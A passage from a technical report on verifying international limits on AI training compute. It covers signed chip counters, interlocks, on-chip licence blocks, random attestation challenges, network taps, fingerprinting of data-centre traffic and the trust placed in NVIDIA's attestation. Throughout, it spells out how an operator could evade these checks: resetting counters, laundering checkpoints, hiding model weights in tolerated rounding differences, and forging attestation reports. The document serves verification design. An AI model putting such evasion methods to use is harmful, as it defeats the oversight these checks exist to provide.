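For the fleet of 10,000 H100s, the verifier has to find out how much of the capacity went to permitted work. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of jobs, and the verifier checks it. The operator then shows that the chip-hours not covered by the register are too few for a violation.

The 10,000 H100s can supply 7.2 million GPU-hours in the month. A training run of 10^25 FLOP needs at least 2.8 million GPU-hours at the full 16-bit rate, or 1.4 million if 8-bit operations count the same as 16-bit ones. If the operator can account for 6 million GPU-hours of other work, the remaining 1.2 million are too few for the run in either format.

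An hour of GPU time is accounted for only if nothing else could have used the GPU during that hour. Serving a chatbot can leave much of a GPU's arithmetic capacity free, and an operator could use that capacity for training. An attested virtual machine that contains only an inference server and has the GPU to itself would rule this out. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that this is harder to show for jobs that a verifier has only classified from outside signals.

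Power measurements can lower the ceiling too. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* treats a site's energy use as a budget:

E = r_d × C_d + r_h × C_h + E_0

The total energy on the meter is E = r_d C_d + r_h C_h + E_0, where C_d and C_h are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, r_d and r_h are the energy each kind of operation takes, and E_0 covers everything else, such as cooling and idle power. The verifier knows only E and C_d. The energy per operation varies with the number format, clock speed, voltage and even the values being multiplied, and the operator controls all of these. An operator can therefore run the declared work efficiently, let the verifier assume it ran inefficiently, and use the difference in energy for hidden work.

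Hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, so the tighter of the two constraints sets the limit. In measurements on A100s, the worst-case limit was 116% of what the machine could do in the declared format. It can exceed 100% because hidden work may use 8-bit integers, which the A100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. A schedule designed to match the expected energy could hide at least 41%. The limit fell to 5.9% only under the strictest conditions, which included letting the verifier re-run the declared work at an observed clock speed and voltage.

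If the A100 percentages also applied to the 10,000 H100s, 5.9% of their monthly ceiling would be 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is small compared with the EU threshold but exceeds the draft agreement's limit. The calculation also assumes that the meter is perfect and that the declared work ran.

### What counts as an operation

A direct count would avoid these assumptions, but the parties would first have to agree on what to count. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* distinguishes hardware operations, which the chip executes, from model FLOP, which the algorithm requires. The two can differ because developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass adds about a third to the hardware operations without changing the finished model. A meter on the chip would include the repeated work, but a developer's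 estimate from the model's size would usually leave it out.

The number format matters even more. An A100 can do 19.5 trillion 32-bit operations per second on its general-purpose cores, and 312 trillion 16-bit operations or 624 trillion 8-bit integer operations on its specialised ones. In 30 days, 10,000 A100s could do 8 × 10^24 operations in 16-bit format or 1.6 × 10^25 in 8-bit. This fleet could reach the EU threshold in a month only if integer operations count. The 2023 US executive order explicitly included them.

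Under a rule like the draft agreement's, the chip would have to report a separate count for each number format, because the verifier has to calculate both the raw total and the 16-bit equivalent.

Chips also usually combine a multiplication and an addition in one step, which by convention counts as two operations. Some GPUs can skip multiplications by zero if a model's zeros follow a suitable pattern, and manufacturers advertise up to twice the normal speed for such models. The parties would have to decide whether to count skipped multiplications. If they do, the ceiling for those GPUs doubles again.

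### A count from measured software

Software on the host can already count the compute used in a declared run from signed training records like those of AICert and Atlas. Petrie and Aarne describe a similar system from the company EQTY Lab, in which the signed record includes code and data loaded after the start.

An auditor with these logs can calculate the model FLOP. For an ordinary language model, the usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The draft agreement would prohibit this run, but it is below the EU threshold.

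The result is reliable only if the logs are accurate, and the auditor has to see details that developers would prefer to keep secret. The result also doesn't cover other programs that ran on the same GPUs, since the developer can start a job without the logging software. Petrie and Aarne think this approach might be secure enough for domestic regulation, where a large effort to attack the software would be hard to hide, but probably not against a sophisticated state with physical access to the machines.

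### A signed counter

A counter in the chip would cover every program that runs on it. In the basic design O'Gara and colleagues describe, meters on the chip record clock cycles or another indicator of activity, preferably inside a protected environment. The chip signs the readings with its own private key, as it does an attestation report. Attackers could tamper with the meter or the protected environment.

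The verifier reads the counter twice and subtracts the first reading from the second. This gives the right answer only if the counter did not reset between readings. Suppose the first reading is 100. The operator does 80 more units of work, restarts the GPU to reset the counter, and does another 101. The second reading is 101, so the verifier calculates one unit of work when the GPU has done 181.

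The chip could store the total in memory that survives a loss of power. Or it could generate a new random session number at every start and include it in the signed reading. The verifier would then notice a restart, but the record of work since the last reading would be lost. A sensible rule would be to assume that the GPU ran at full speed during that time, which removes the incentive to cut the power before a reading.

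Frequent readings would keep the charge small. If the verifier read the 10,000 H100s every hour and each restarted once a day, it would charge each GPU for up to one hour of full-speed use a day. That comes to about 10^24 FLOP a month across all the GPUs, as much as the draft agreement's entire limit for a new model. Readings every five minutes would reduce the charge to about 9 × 10^22 FLOP a month.

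Signed counters would distinguish an idle fleet from a busy one. If a whole site's total stayed below the threshold, the verifier could stop checking. But a site that serves a popular chatbot could easily exceed the threshold without training anything.

### The counters already on the GPU

The H100 already has performance counters. According to Ansari, who cites a RAND report, they track FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, power consumption, and NVLink and PCIe traffic. Such counters are mainly meant to help programmers find out why their code is slow.

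That purpose explains several of their weaknesses as evidence. A profiling tool selects what to count, starts the counters, runs some code and collects the results, so whoever controls the tool controls when counting begins and ends. The tool also slows the job considerably. Ansari notes that the counters can be accessed through firmware interfaces and considers them the weakest of the metering options against an adversary.

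In confidential-computing mode, the counters work only in the developer setting because, as Nertney explains, a spy could use them to infer what a customer is doing. The server's management controller can normally read performance data through a separate connection, but in this mode it can read only anonymous information about the card's health. On an H100, an inspector therefore has to choose between full protection for the customer and access to the counters.

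Firmware could avoid this conflict by revealing much less. A total for the whole day would tell a spy very little, since the danger comes from readings detailed enough to show how activity changes from moment to moment. To turn the existing counters into evidence, NVIDIA would have to:

- keep the relevant counters running at all times, with a separate total for each number format;
- prevent the driver and other host software from changing the totals;
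- save the totals across restarts, or number the sessions;
- add the totals to the signed attestation report.

The compute totals change constantly, so they would belong in the report's opaque block and not among the 64 measurement records, which must match fixed values. The firmware versions in the report would confirm that the GPU was running the metering firmware when it produced the reading.

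Adding a signed counter would require NVIDIA's cooperation, since its GPUs accept only firmware it has signed. The existing hardware may be adequate, though. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that NVIDIA's GPUs contain 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors, some of which run the firmware that manages the chip and have access to everything in it. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimates that existing chips could support a related scheme within a year, in which a chip stops working unless it has an unused licence from a regulator. The scheme requires verified firmware, protection against reinstalling old firmware, and secure memory that survives a loss of power. Public documents suggest that the H100 has all three, and a signed counter would need much the same features.

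### Adding many chips into one training run

Even thousands of correct counts do not show how much compute went into a particular model. In Petrie and Aarne's example, a developer claims to use 80% of a data centre for inference and 20% for training, when the whole site is being used for one training run. A developer could also present one long run as several unrelated shorter ones.

One proposal is to put a trusted device, called an interlock, on the path by which data enters and leaves each GPU. The interlock would log every chip whose work could have influenced the data now on its GPU, and the log would travel with the data.

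1. The operator switches each GPU off and on again, which erases any data left in its memory.
2. The interlock generates a new session number and sets the count for that session to zero.
3. Whenever the GPU sends data to another GPU, the interlock attaches its entire log.
4. The receiving interlock copies any sources it did not have. For sources already in its log, it keeps the higher count.

Keeping a separate log entry for each source prevents double counting. Suppose GPU A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to GPU B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each GPU kept only a running total, B's total would be 3,000, which already includes A's 2,000, and A would add it to its own 2,000 to get 5,000. With separate entries, A's log contains 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, a total of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne calculate that a log for a million sources would take up about 30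 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that GPUs exchange during training.

The obvious way to cheat is to save a half-trained model, start a new session and load the model as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne call this laundering. Under their scheme, the interlock records a hash of all data from outside. An auditor then has to confirm either that the data are what the developer claims, such as text written by people, or that they existed several months ago. If each run may use at most 10^26 FLOP and data must be three months old, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP by chaining runs together. Small amounts of unexplained data could pass, but the interlock would keep a tally of them.

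The log records everything that might have affected the model, which does not quite match the draft agreement's definition. It would include the work of a second model that wrote synthetic training text, and that model's own training if its weights arrived with a log. It would also add together two unrelated jobs if the operator ran them one after the other without switching the GPU off. The draft counts large hyperparameter searches, in which a developer trains many trial models to find good settings, but the log would miss nearly all of that compute because a person can carry the result to the final run as a handful of numbers. The log would also miss failed attempts at generating synthetic data, because they are never sent anywhere.

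A few compromised devices could also make the scheme undercount compute. O'Gara and colleagues, discussing limits on cluster size, warn that a small number of compromised chips could act as a bridge and carry averaged gradients between two supposedly separate clusters. If an interlock on such a bridge left the other cluster out of its log, the total would omit the compute of thousands of GPUs.

### Meters spread across the chip

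One proposal would make tampering much harder by building thousands of copies of the meter into the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes small "security blocks" distributed among the circuits that do the arithmetic. Each block performs a simple but essential task, such as adding numbers or routing data, and has an allowance that falls by one with every operation. When the allowance runs out, the block stops doing its task and the chip's results become useless.

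The allowance is zero when the chip is switched on. The block generates a nonce, which the chip's owner sends to the licensing authority. The authority returns a signed licence that raises the allowance and is valid only for that nonce. The block holds only a public key for checking signatures, so an attacker has no secret to extract.

Petrie designed the blocks as an off-switch, and his paper does not describe a signed count. But a licensing authority could calculate an upper limit on the compute used by adding up the allowances it has issued, since a chip cannot do more work than its licences permit. Any allowance lost when the power goes off would only make the estimate too high. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes licences of this kind with FLOP quotas, after which a chip would stop or slow down sharply, and identifies forged licences as a major risk.

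To convert an allowance into FLOP, the designers would have to place blocks in the arithmetic circuits, with a known number of operations per unit of allowance. Blocks elsewhere count other small tasks, such as moving a data packet, which do not correspond to a fixed number of multiplications.

Security would come mainly from the number of blocks, because an attacker has to disable most of them without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie considers several other ways to defeat the design. An operator might write programs that use only parts of the chip without blocks, so auditors would need to check the layout to confirm that every path passes through several of them. Someone might add a hidden flaw during design or manufacture, which auditors would look for by taking apart a sample of finished chips. Ansari objects that the blocks are exposed across the whole chip, with no single protective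 barrier around them.

A state might object more strongly to the off-switch, because whoever controls the licences could shut down the state's AI industry. Petrie notes that if an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would stop working permanently. He suggests keeping several backups and requiring a group of parties to sign licences together. A treaty that needed only a count could do without the switch, but each block would then need a secure way to report its total.

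### A processor beside the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes FlexHEG, a design that puts an AI chip and a second processor, called the guarantee processor, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It could inspect the data and instructions going in and out, and sign statements about them without revealing the data. Its design would ideally be open, so that rival states could examine it. Petrie and Aarne's interlock is a version of this idea.

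A guarantee processor is well placed to add up the work of many chips, but it still needs a measurement of its own chip's work. Petrie and Aarne assume it can get one, and suggest reading the performance counters, examining the programs sent to the GPU, or estimating the work from power use. The first method depends on the AI chip's own counters, and the third has the same uncertainty about energy per operation as a meter on the power cable.

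Examining the programs is more promising. The developer's software would declare each operation as it happens, such as multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. This takes about 2 × 4,096³, or 1.4 × 10^11, FLOP, so the guarantee processor can calculate the compute used from the declaration. To check the declarations, it would repeat a random part of each calculation and compare the results. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it roughly as much computing power as one of the 192 processing units in a Blackwell GPU. They consider this kind of logging the most valuable research goal, and estimate that it would take about 24 person-years to develop the language for the declarations, the checks, and the tools that translate GPU programs into that language.

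For GPUs already in use, they think the network card is the best place for the guarantee processor, because it is replaceable and already handles data between servers. However, GPUs within a server or rack exchange data directly over NVLink, at about 900 gigabytes per second for an H100, bypassing the network card, so the card would probably have to treat all the connected GPUs as one unit. Large cloud companies also have their own network hardware, which would be costly to replace.

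The enclosure is also hard to secure. Some AI chips give off as much as 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure has to let air or coolant through. Engineers may also need to open it for repairs, which gives an operator an excuse to get inside. A larger enclosure is easier to build but more likely to contain a part that fails. Petrie and Aarne believe states can probably break into the best enclosures available today, although they do not know how much this would cost per device. For verification, they think it may be enough if tampering with many devices would leave visible traces.

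Ansari's main objection to using one guarantee processor is that it creates a single point of failure, which thousands of security blocks would not. He still prefers the guarantee processor to the other designs for international agreements, but would use the existing performance counters for domestic rules where companies cooperate.

### Cost and time

None of these designs is ready. Ansari rates on-chip metering as requiring research and development, meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype, but it measures power instead of counting operations.

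| Design | Stated cost | Stated time |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware on existing GPUs | No figure given | Within a year for the related licensing scheme (2024 estimate) |
| Security blocks in the chip | About 0.5% of an H100's transistors for 10,000 blocks | 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, then 4 years to spread |
| Guarantee processor added to existing machines | $10 million to $100 million for an outside research project | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy |
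| Guarantee processor built into new hardware | No separate figure | 3.7 to 7.9 years until it displaces older chips |

The research budget does not include the cost of manufacturing the devices or installing them in data centres. Petrie and Aarne think developers might accept cost increases of 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances, about 5% to satisfy regulations, and 20% if there were strong support at the highest level. They roughly estimate that encrypting all the traffic between GPUs, which an interlock might need to do, would take computation equal to 3% of an H100's capacity.

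Much of the delay comes from replacing old chips. The range of 3.7 to 7.9 years is the sum of one to four years to change the leading chip designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to make the previous generation uncompetitive for frontier training. If development of on-chip mechanisms had started when Ansari published his assessment in April 2026, widespread use would come between late 2031 and early 2034, according to the other estimate in the table.

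During the changeover, a verifier could use signed counts for the new, metered GPUs and the inventory ceiling for the rest. If half of the 10,000 H100s had no meter, those 5,000 GPUs would still have a ceiling of 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP a month, which is enough for a run above the EU threshold even if the metered half were idle.

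## Showing that no job was left out

The checks on models, training and compute all start from a job that the operator has declared. The completeness claim is that the operator ran no others. Today's attestation reports support this claim the least of the four workload claims. A GPU produces a report only on request, and the report doesn't cover the time before or after.

Suppose an inspector collects a report from a GPU every morning at nine. At ten on Monday, the operator restarts the GPU with firmware that the agreement forbids, trains a model overnight, and restarts it with approved firmware at eight on Tuesday. Both morning reports pass. The H100 appears to derive the same signing key whenever it starts in the same state, so Tuesday's report does not reveal the two restarts. If the inspector never collects a report from a GPU, or the GPU is not on the register, there is no evidence about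 it.

### Random challenges

An inspector can do better by requesting reports at random times. Suppose a GPU runs forbidden firmware 5% of the time, or 36 hours in a 30-day month. A challenge, which is a request for a report with a fresh nonce, then has a 95% chance of finding approved firmware. The chance that 60 independent challenges all do so is 0.95^60, or 4.6%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of catching the operator.

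The probability of detection is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the share of time a GPU runs forbidden firmware and n is the number of challenges. The formula also works for a fleet, with p as the share of GPUs running forbidden firmware. If 500 of 10,000 GPUs run it all month, 60 challenges to randomly chosen GPUs have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Cankaya applies the formula to audits of computing records in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If 300 checks find no false records, the false share is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. If 3,000 checks find none, the limit is about 0.1%.

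However, a treaty limits an absolute amount of compute, which can be a very small share of a large fleet's capacity. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the draft agreement's Strict Threshold, would take at least 3.9% of what 10,000 H100s can do in a month. If the run required forbidden firmware, 60 challenges would catch it about 91% of the time. A run of 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, could take as little as 0.04%, and 60 challenges would catch it about 2% of the time. The inspector would need about 7,700 challenges for a 95% chance of catching it. That is less than one per GPU per month, so sampling takes little effort even for small violations.

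These figures assume that the operator cannot predict or prepare for a challenge. An operator with an hour to reply could restart the GPU with approved firmware first. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest randomly timed challenges that require a quick answer. They add that such challenges may be incompatible with an air gap, which keeps a secure cluster disconnected from outside networks. In that case, the inspector might need a device inside the building to send the challenges.

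The more serious limit is that challenges detect only changed firmware. Approved firmware runs training jobs too, so the operator could train a forbidden model on every GPU all month and still pass all 7,700 challenges. Challenges help show that no job was left out only if the approved software records every job. Removing the recorder would then change the measurements, which a random challenge could detect. Much of this software would run on the host, so the inspector would have to challenge the CPUs as well as the GPUs.

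### Counting jobs from the inside

Baker and colleagues propose system software that would be such a recorder, signing a certificate for each job. But a prover could delete an awkward certificate or run a job without the software.

Many chips let their owners turn off secure boot. To keep the software in place, the vendor could issue a firmware update that removes this option. Hardware vendors have tried this before, but their versions had flaws that attackers could exploit. The chip could also contain a counter that goes up by one for every clock cycle it runs without properly signed firmware. If the count had not changed since the last inspection, this would show that the chip had not run without such firmware in that time. The counter has to be large enough not to overflow. At two billion cycles per second, a 32-bit counter would return to zero in about two seconds, but a 64-bit counter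 would last almost 300 years.

The chip could store a count of the certificates it has issued, which would reveal any deletions. Suppose the count was 4,310 at the start of the month and 4,722 at the end. The chip issued 412 certificates that month, so if the prover hands over only 409, three are missing. The inspector sends a nonce with each request for the count. Baker and colleagues would also count certificates still in preparation, since a prover could otherwise keep a job running past the inspection. Like a compute counter, the count must keep its value when the chip loses power. For example, the chip could permanently burn a fuse for each certificate.

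A chip without suitable storage could keep the certificates in ordinary memory, as long as it never loses power. To check this, the inspector sends it an encrypted password at startup and asks for it back later. A chip that has restarted no longer has the password. But honest operators have to restart GPUs too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* uses a rate of about one unexpected failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, based on Meta's training of its Llama 3 model. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would have about 144 failures a month, and the inspector would need another way to account for each gap.

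A two-minute test and a month of training each produce one certificate, so counting certificates does not show how large the missing jobs were. Baker and colleagues suggest recording the GPU-hours behind each certificate, so that the certificates can be used for compute accounting. Suppose 10,000 GPUs have 7.2 million GPU-hours available in a month, and their certificates add up to 6.9 million. The missing 300,000 would be enough for about 10^24 FLOP on H100s at full rated speed, so the inspector could not ignore the 4% gap. This method works best when the prover says that its chips were busy almost all the time, since otherwise it can attribute any gap to idle chips. The system software also has to detect overclocking, which lets a chip do more work per hour than the inspector assumes.

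Another approach is to make the certificates a condition for using the chip. Each chip would periodically send its certificates to the verifier and restrict its own functions if no confirmation arrived in time. This is a form of the offline licensing described earlier, in which the licence also confirms that the verifier received the certificates. Unlike a count, it would also affect chips that are missing from the register, because nobody would renew their licences.

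To avoid giving a rival state a way to shut down the prover's chips, Baker and colleagues suggest letting a small set of those chips approve the licences while the verifier monitors all communication with that set. The verifier would learn of every licence but could not withhold one. The prover would want to keep spare approving chips in secure places in case someone sabotaged the first set.

Several of these methods could come as software or firmware updates.

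| Method | On existing chips | With new hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent secure boot | Possible by firmware update, if the startup code has no exploitable flaw | Needed if that code is flawed and read-only |
| Counter of cycles without signed firmware | Not possible without a suitable circuit | A counter that nobody can reset |
| Count of certificates | Possible if firmware can use protected storage, which public documents suggest the H100 has | Fuses or a one-way counter |
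| Password held in memory | Possible by firmware update, with uninterrupted power | Not needed |
| GPU-hours per certificate | Possible in the host's system software | Perhaps a protected clock |
| Licences in exchange for certificates | Possible by firmware update on chips like the H100 | Tamper-proofing against physical attack |

Baker and colleagues published these methods in July 2025 as proposals, without tests.

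### Tapping the cluster's own network

A verifier can avoid relying on the prover's chips by monitoring the cables between them with network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a link. If a thousand GPUs are secretly training a model together, they have to exchange gradients, and that traffic would not match the declared jobs.

Baker and colleagues compare taps on the links between GPUs with taps on the links between servers. Taps between GPUs would reveal the most, but those links use NVLink, which is proprietary and carries terabytes per second. The GPU's memory is even harder to tap because it sits in the same package as the processor. Links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes per second and use more open, replaceable parts, but a tap there misses everything that happens inside a server. That gap may not matter much for older hardware, because a server with eight H100s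 would need four years at full rated speed to reach 10^24 FLOP, although it could reach 10^22 in about 15 days.

Even at 100 gigabytes per second, a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it would have to keep a random sample or process the data as they pass. The log would include the kernels that the host sends to the GPU. The verifier would re-run some of the logged kernels on chips that both sides had secured, to confirm that the kernels' instructions do what they appear to do.

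The verifier would then have to show that the cluster ran the declared code and nothing else. It could predict the traffic from the declared code, or try to reconstruct the code from the traffic. Baker and colleagues call this an unsolved problem.

### Fingerprinting what enters and leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (June 2026) proposes a simpler target, the traffic between the data centre and the outside world, on the grounds that a hidden training run is of little use until the result leaves the building.

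1. A gateway device sits on every link to the outside. It overwrites the parts of each packet's header in which someone could hide a message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries no message either.
2. The device hashes the contents of the packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier. An optical splitter, a passive piece of glass that duplicates a light signal, gives the prover a copy so that it can check that nothing else goes out.
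3. The prover stores the data behind the hashes.
4. The verifier later picks some hashes at random. The prover must deliver the matching data to a secure facility, where the verifier checks them against the hashes and re-runs the declared jobs that supposedly produced them.

A prover that disguised a secret model as chatbot answers would have to explain those answers, but re-running the declared chatbot would not reproduce them. According to the paper, if 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 random challenges give a 96% chance of detecting at least one, however much traffic there is.

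As with firmware, the share can be much smaller than that. The design assumes about 200 bytes of packaging per output token, so 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens per second each would send out about 80 gigabytes per second, or 6,900 terabytes a day. A one-terabyte model would be only 0.014% of a day's traffic, and 3,200 challenges would have about a 37% chance of finding part of it. A 95% chance would take about 20,700 challenges, or 620,000 if the prover spread the model over a month. This may still be feasible, since Cankaya expects an automated system to screen millions of workloads a day.

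Sampling does not help against a message hidden in answers that pass the replay. Like AFTUNE, the replay has to tolerate small rounding differences, so a prover can encode information by choosing among the tolerated answers. Based on earlier research, the paper estimates that a prover could hide about 0.1 bits per token this way. Across the same 200,000 GPUs, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case in which the GPUs are fully busy and the prover controls every answer.

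The main remedy is to make the replay exact. If the prover logs details such as the software version and the number of requests the GPU processed together, the verifier should be able to reproduce the output bit for bit. The other leaks are much smaller. For example, a prover could fake hardware failures and encode a message by choosing where each answer breaks off, but at normal failure rates this would leak only about one kilobit a day.

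The method also does not detect the hidden job itself. A prover could train a secret model, use it inside the building, and send out only a few sentences of its advice. The paper leaves detection of such a job to separate checks on how much computing took place. The method also sets no limit on information hidden in users' requests to the data centre.

No one had built the gateway when the paper appeared. A Python simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while one typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, about 2,500 times as much. Similar devices exist, including a programmable network switch that researchers at Rice University used to clean headers at 100 gigabits per second. A demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, according to the paper.

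### A full system on paper

In the working draft, Cankaya, who is also the first author of the fingerprinting paper, combines such taps with an auditing facility. The prover adds a manifest listing which hashes belong to which job or file. The verifier selects hashes, and the data behind them go to three isolated computers in the prover's building, supplied by the prover, the verifier and a third party respectively. All three computers repeat the work, and a result leaves the room only if their results match.

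Under the draft, a prover that cannot produce data matching a hash fails the audit. If the data match but the replay gives a different output, the parties investigate, because the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault. They also investigate if the three computers disagree, and in that case no result leaves the room. Cankaya stresses that a mismatch alone does not show its cause, and that a prover who can blame every anomaly on a malfunction has less reason to fear detection. The parties would therefore have to measure the normal rate of faults and agree in advance on how to investigate.

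The draft also describes a way to leave no room for a hidden job. The verifier fills all of a machine's free memory with random numbers, then asks for some of them back at unpredictable positions. A machine that has replaced the numbers with a secret model can answer only by fetching them from elsewhere, which takes longer. Reading from a server's own memory takes around 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching from another server takes one to two microseconds. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes and filling their solid-state drives would take hours, so operators would lose some computing time.

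For inference, the tapped perimeter could be a group of a few hundred chips. Training is harder because the perimeter might have to include the entire cluster. Otherwise the taps would have to sample the much faster links that carry gradients.

| Part of the system | State according to Cankaya's draft |
|---|---|
| Taps that copy and record traffic | In commercial use; Deutsche Börse tapped its exchange network in Frankfurt with 60 devices |
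| Device that cleans headers and timing | Built with a programmable switch; not yet built in fixed circuits, which would be harder to hack |
| Splitting light signals at the speeds of AI networks | Under test at the engineering company Amodo Design |
| Exact replay of a model's output | Shown for one model with 4 billion parameters; not yet optimised for speed |
| Filling memory with random numbers | First experiments at Amodo Design |
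| Telling one server's memory from another's by response time over the network | Not demonstrated |
| Auditing room with three independent computers | Designed; nuclear arms control has produced simpler forerunners |

Nobody has assembled the whole system. Cankaya published the draft partly to invite corrections, and one question it leaves open is whether a data centre's incoming traffic can fully explain its outgoing traffic. Much of the traffic on these links, such as file transfers and administrators' sessions, has nothing to do with AI models. The design also needs guards, cameras and sensors around the building, because a prover could otherwise bypass the taps by using a radio transmitter or sending a signal over the power line.

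### When the traffic is encrypted

Confidential computing makes taps much less informative, because a tap on a link it encrypts records only ciphertext. The inspector can still measure how much data moved and when, and can hash the ciphertext to detect any later change to the prover's stored copy. But without the key, the inspector cannot tell a program from a block of weights, or a gradient from a user's conversation.

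One remedy is to tap the network where the data are readable. Traffic from outside is often decrypted at a gateway inside the data centre, and in the fingerprinting design, the device sits just behind that gateway. This works only if the operator leaves the internal links unencrypted.

If the operator does encrypt them, the device can hash the ciphertext, and the prover can store the session keys with the original data. The auditing computers would decrypt the chosen samples later, when the keys are no longer in use. Baker and colleagues also suggest disclosing keys this way, but only to chips that the prover oversees, and only if the hardware allows it. On an H100, the driver inside the virtual machine shares the keys with the GPU, so an approved driver could presumably save them. For traffic between GPUs, the keys may never leave the chips, in which case NVIDIA would have to provide a way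 to release them.

If the prover can choose the keys freely, it can hide information in them. The fingerprinting paper suggests generating the keys by a coin-flip protocol, in which each side commits to a random number before seeing the other's, and the two numbers together determine the key.

Baker and colleagues also suggest turning confidential computing off for ordinary work and using it only for occasional tests on a small part of the hardware. The taps could then read the traffic, but the operator's customers would lose protection they may be paying for. On today's GPUs, the inspector might also lose attestation for most of the fleet, since NVIDIA built attestation for confidential computing.

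### Accounting for a whole site

Power meters avoid the encryption problem because they do not read data. Baker and colleagues would use them to check that the declared jobs account for nearly all the work a site did. Meters can show how many hours each server was active, but not how much arithmetic it did. An AI chip may achieve from less than 1% to around 90% of its rated speed, depending on the job and how well the programmers have tuned it.

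The simplest of their methods assumes that the declared jobs ran efficiently:

GPU-hours accounted for = declared FLOP ÷ (rated FLOP per GPU-hour × assumed utilisation)

Suppose a prover declares a permitted training run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP on H100s, and the verifier assumes 50% utilisation, which Baker and colleagues describe as common for training. The run then accounts for 1.7 million GPU-hours. If an honest prover managed only 35%, the run took 2.4 million GPU-hours, which leaves 700,000 unexplained. At 50% utilisation, that is enough for another 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the prover appears to have had time for a forbidden run. If the verifier instead assumes 35%, a prover who secretly achieves 50% can hide a run of that size.

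To narrow this gap, the verifier could base its assumption on similar jobs at other sites, or help the prover's engineers reach the assumed efficiency. It could calculate the work from the energy used, but the A100 measurements described earlier show how loose such limits can be. The verifier could also compare the power pattern of each declared job with the pattern expected for it, though a prover might defeat this by running the job in fewer GPU-hours while keeping the pattern.

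A prover could also exaggerate its declared work to make room for a hidden job. Baker and colleagues describe three ways of doing so and a check for each.

- The prover declares the same job several times. The verifier can look for near-duplicates and require them to be rare.
- The prover submits code full of useless calculations that it never ran. The verifier can search the code for them with a compiler or an AI model, but Baker and colleagues expect this to be the hardest of the three to catch.
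- The prover declares inference whose answers it can predict without running the whole model. The verifier can demand some of the intermediate results and reproduce them.

A few ordinary electricity meters can cover a whole building, but their readings include cooling and network equipment, which the verifier has to subtract. Meters on each server's power supply are more precise, and measuring each chip separately could mean modifying the servers. In every case, inspectors would also need to look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the readings with the building's cooling equipment and heat output. Their accounting method is still a proposal.

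### Chips missing from the register

Certificate counts, taps and meters cover only the chips and buildings that the verifier knows about. To cover the rest, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Small sites that train one model together could be hard to detect, whereas the supply chain for AI chips is narrow. The verifier would first locate the chips through declarations, inspections and factory monitoring, then make sure they stay there, for example with security cameras.

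The verifier could also check a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction, as Baker and colleagues propose. They cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-center GPUs in 2023. A secret cluster of 10,000 would contain 0.25% of these. By the formula for random challenges, asking to see about 1,200 randomly chosen GPUs would give a 95% chance of picking at least one of the hidden ones. This requires a complete list of the chips that left the factory, the right to see any of them, and rules for chips that their owners report as lost or scrapped, since a prover would probably report the hidden ones that way.

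Employees may know about jobs and sites that no instrument covers. Large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of people, and Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier ask some of them whether the declarations match what they have seen. The agreement could require the prover to send many employees on regular visits to an office the verifier controls, to keep the prover from identifying informants. These interviews need no new technology, but a prover could limit what each employee knows and choose loyal people for the secret work.

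## Relying on reports when the vendor or the site is distrusted

Every check that uses attestation assumes that only a genuine chip in the reported state can sign the report. Weight hashes, signed compute totals and certificate counts all depend on that signature. If someone can produce it any other way, none of these records proves anything.

Random sampling cannot catch GPUs whose reports the operator can forge. If 500 of 10,000 GPUs run forbidden firmware, 60 random challenges have a 95% chance of finding at least one. That chance falls to 45% if the operator can forge good reports for 400 of the 500. If it can forge them for all 500, the chance is zero regardless of the number of challenges.

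The vendor could produce false signatures because it certifies the keys, and the operator might be able to because it has physical access to the chips.

### What NVIDIA vouches for

An inspector with a copy of NVIDIA's root certificate can check the signatures on a report without asking anyone, but has to trust NVIDIA about what the signatures mean.

| What NVIDIA vouches for | If it is false | What an inspector can check alone |
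|---|---|---|
| Device certificates: each certified key is inside a genuine GPU | A GPU that does not exist can pass | The signatures, and a physical count of the GPUs |
| Reference values: each hash belongs to the firmware NVIDIA describes | Altered firmware can pass | The signature on the file, and whether the values for a version have changed since an earlier copy |
| Revocation status: NVIDIA has withdrawn none of the certificates | A chip or firmware version with a known flaw can pass, or a good one can fail | Only whether NVIDIA's answer has changed |
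| Firmware: the closed code does what NVIDIA claims | A valid report can contain false measurements | Very little |

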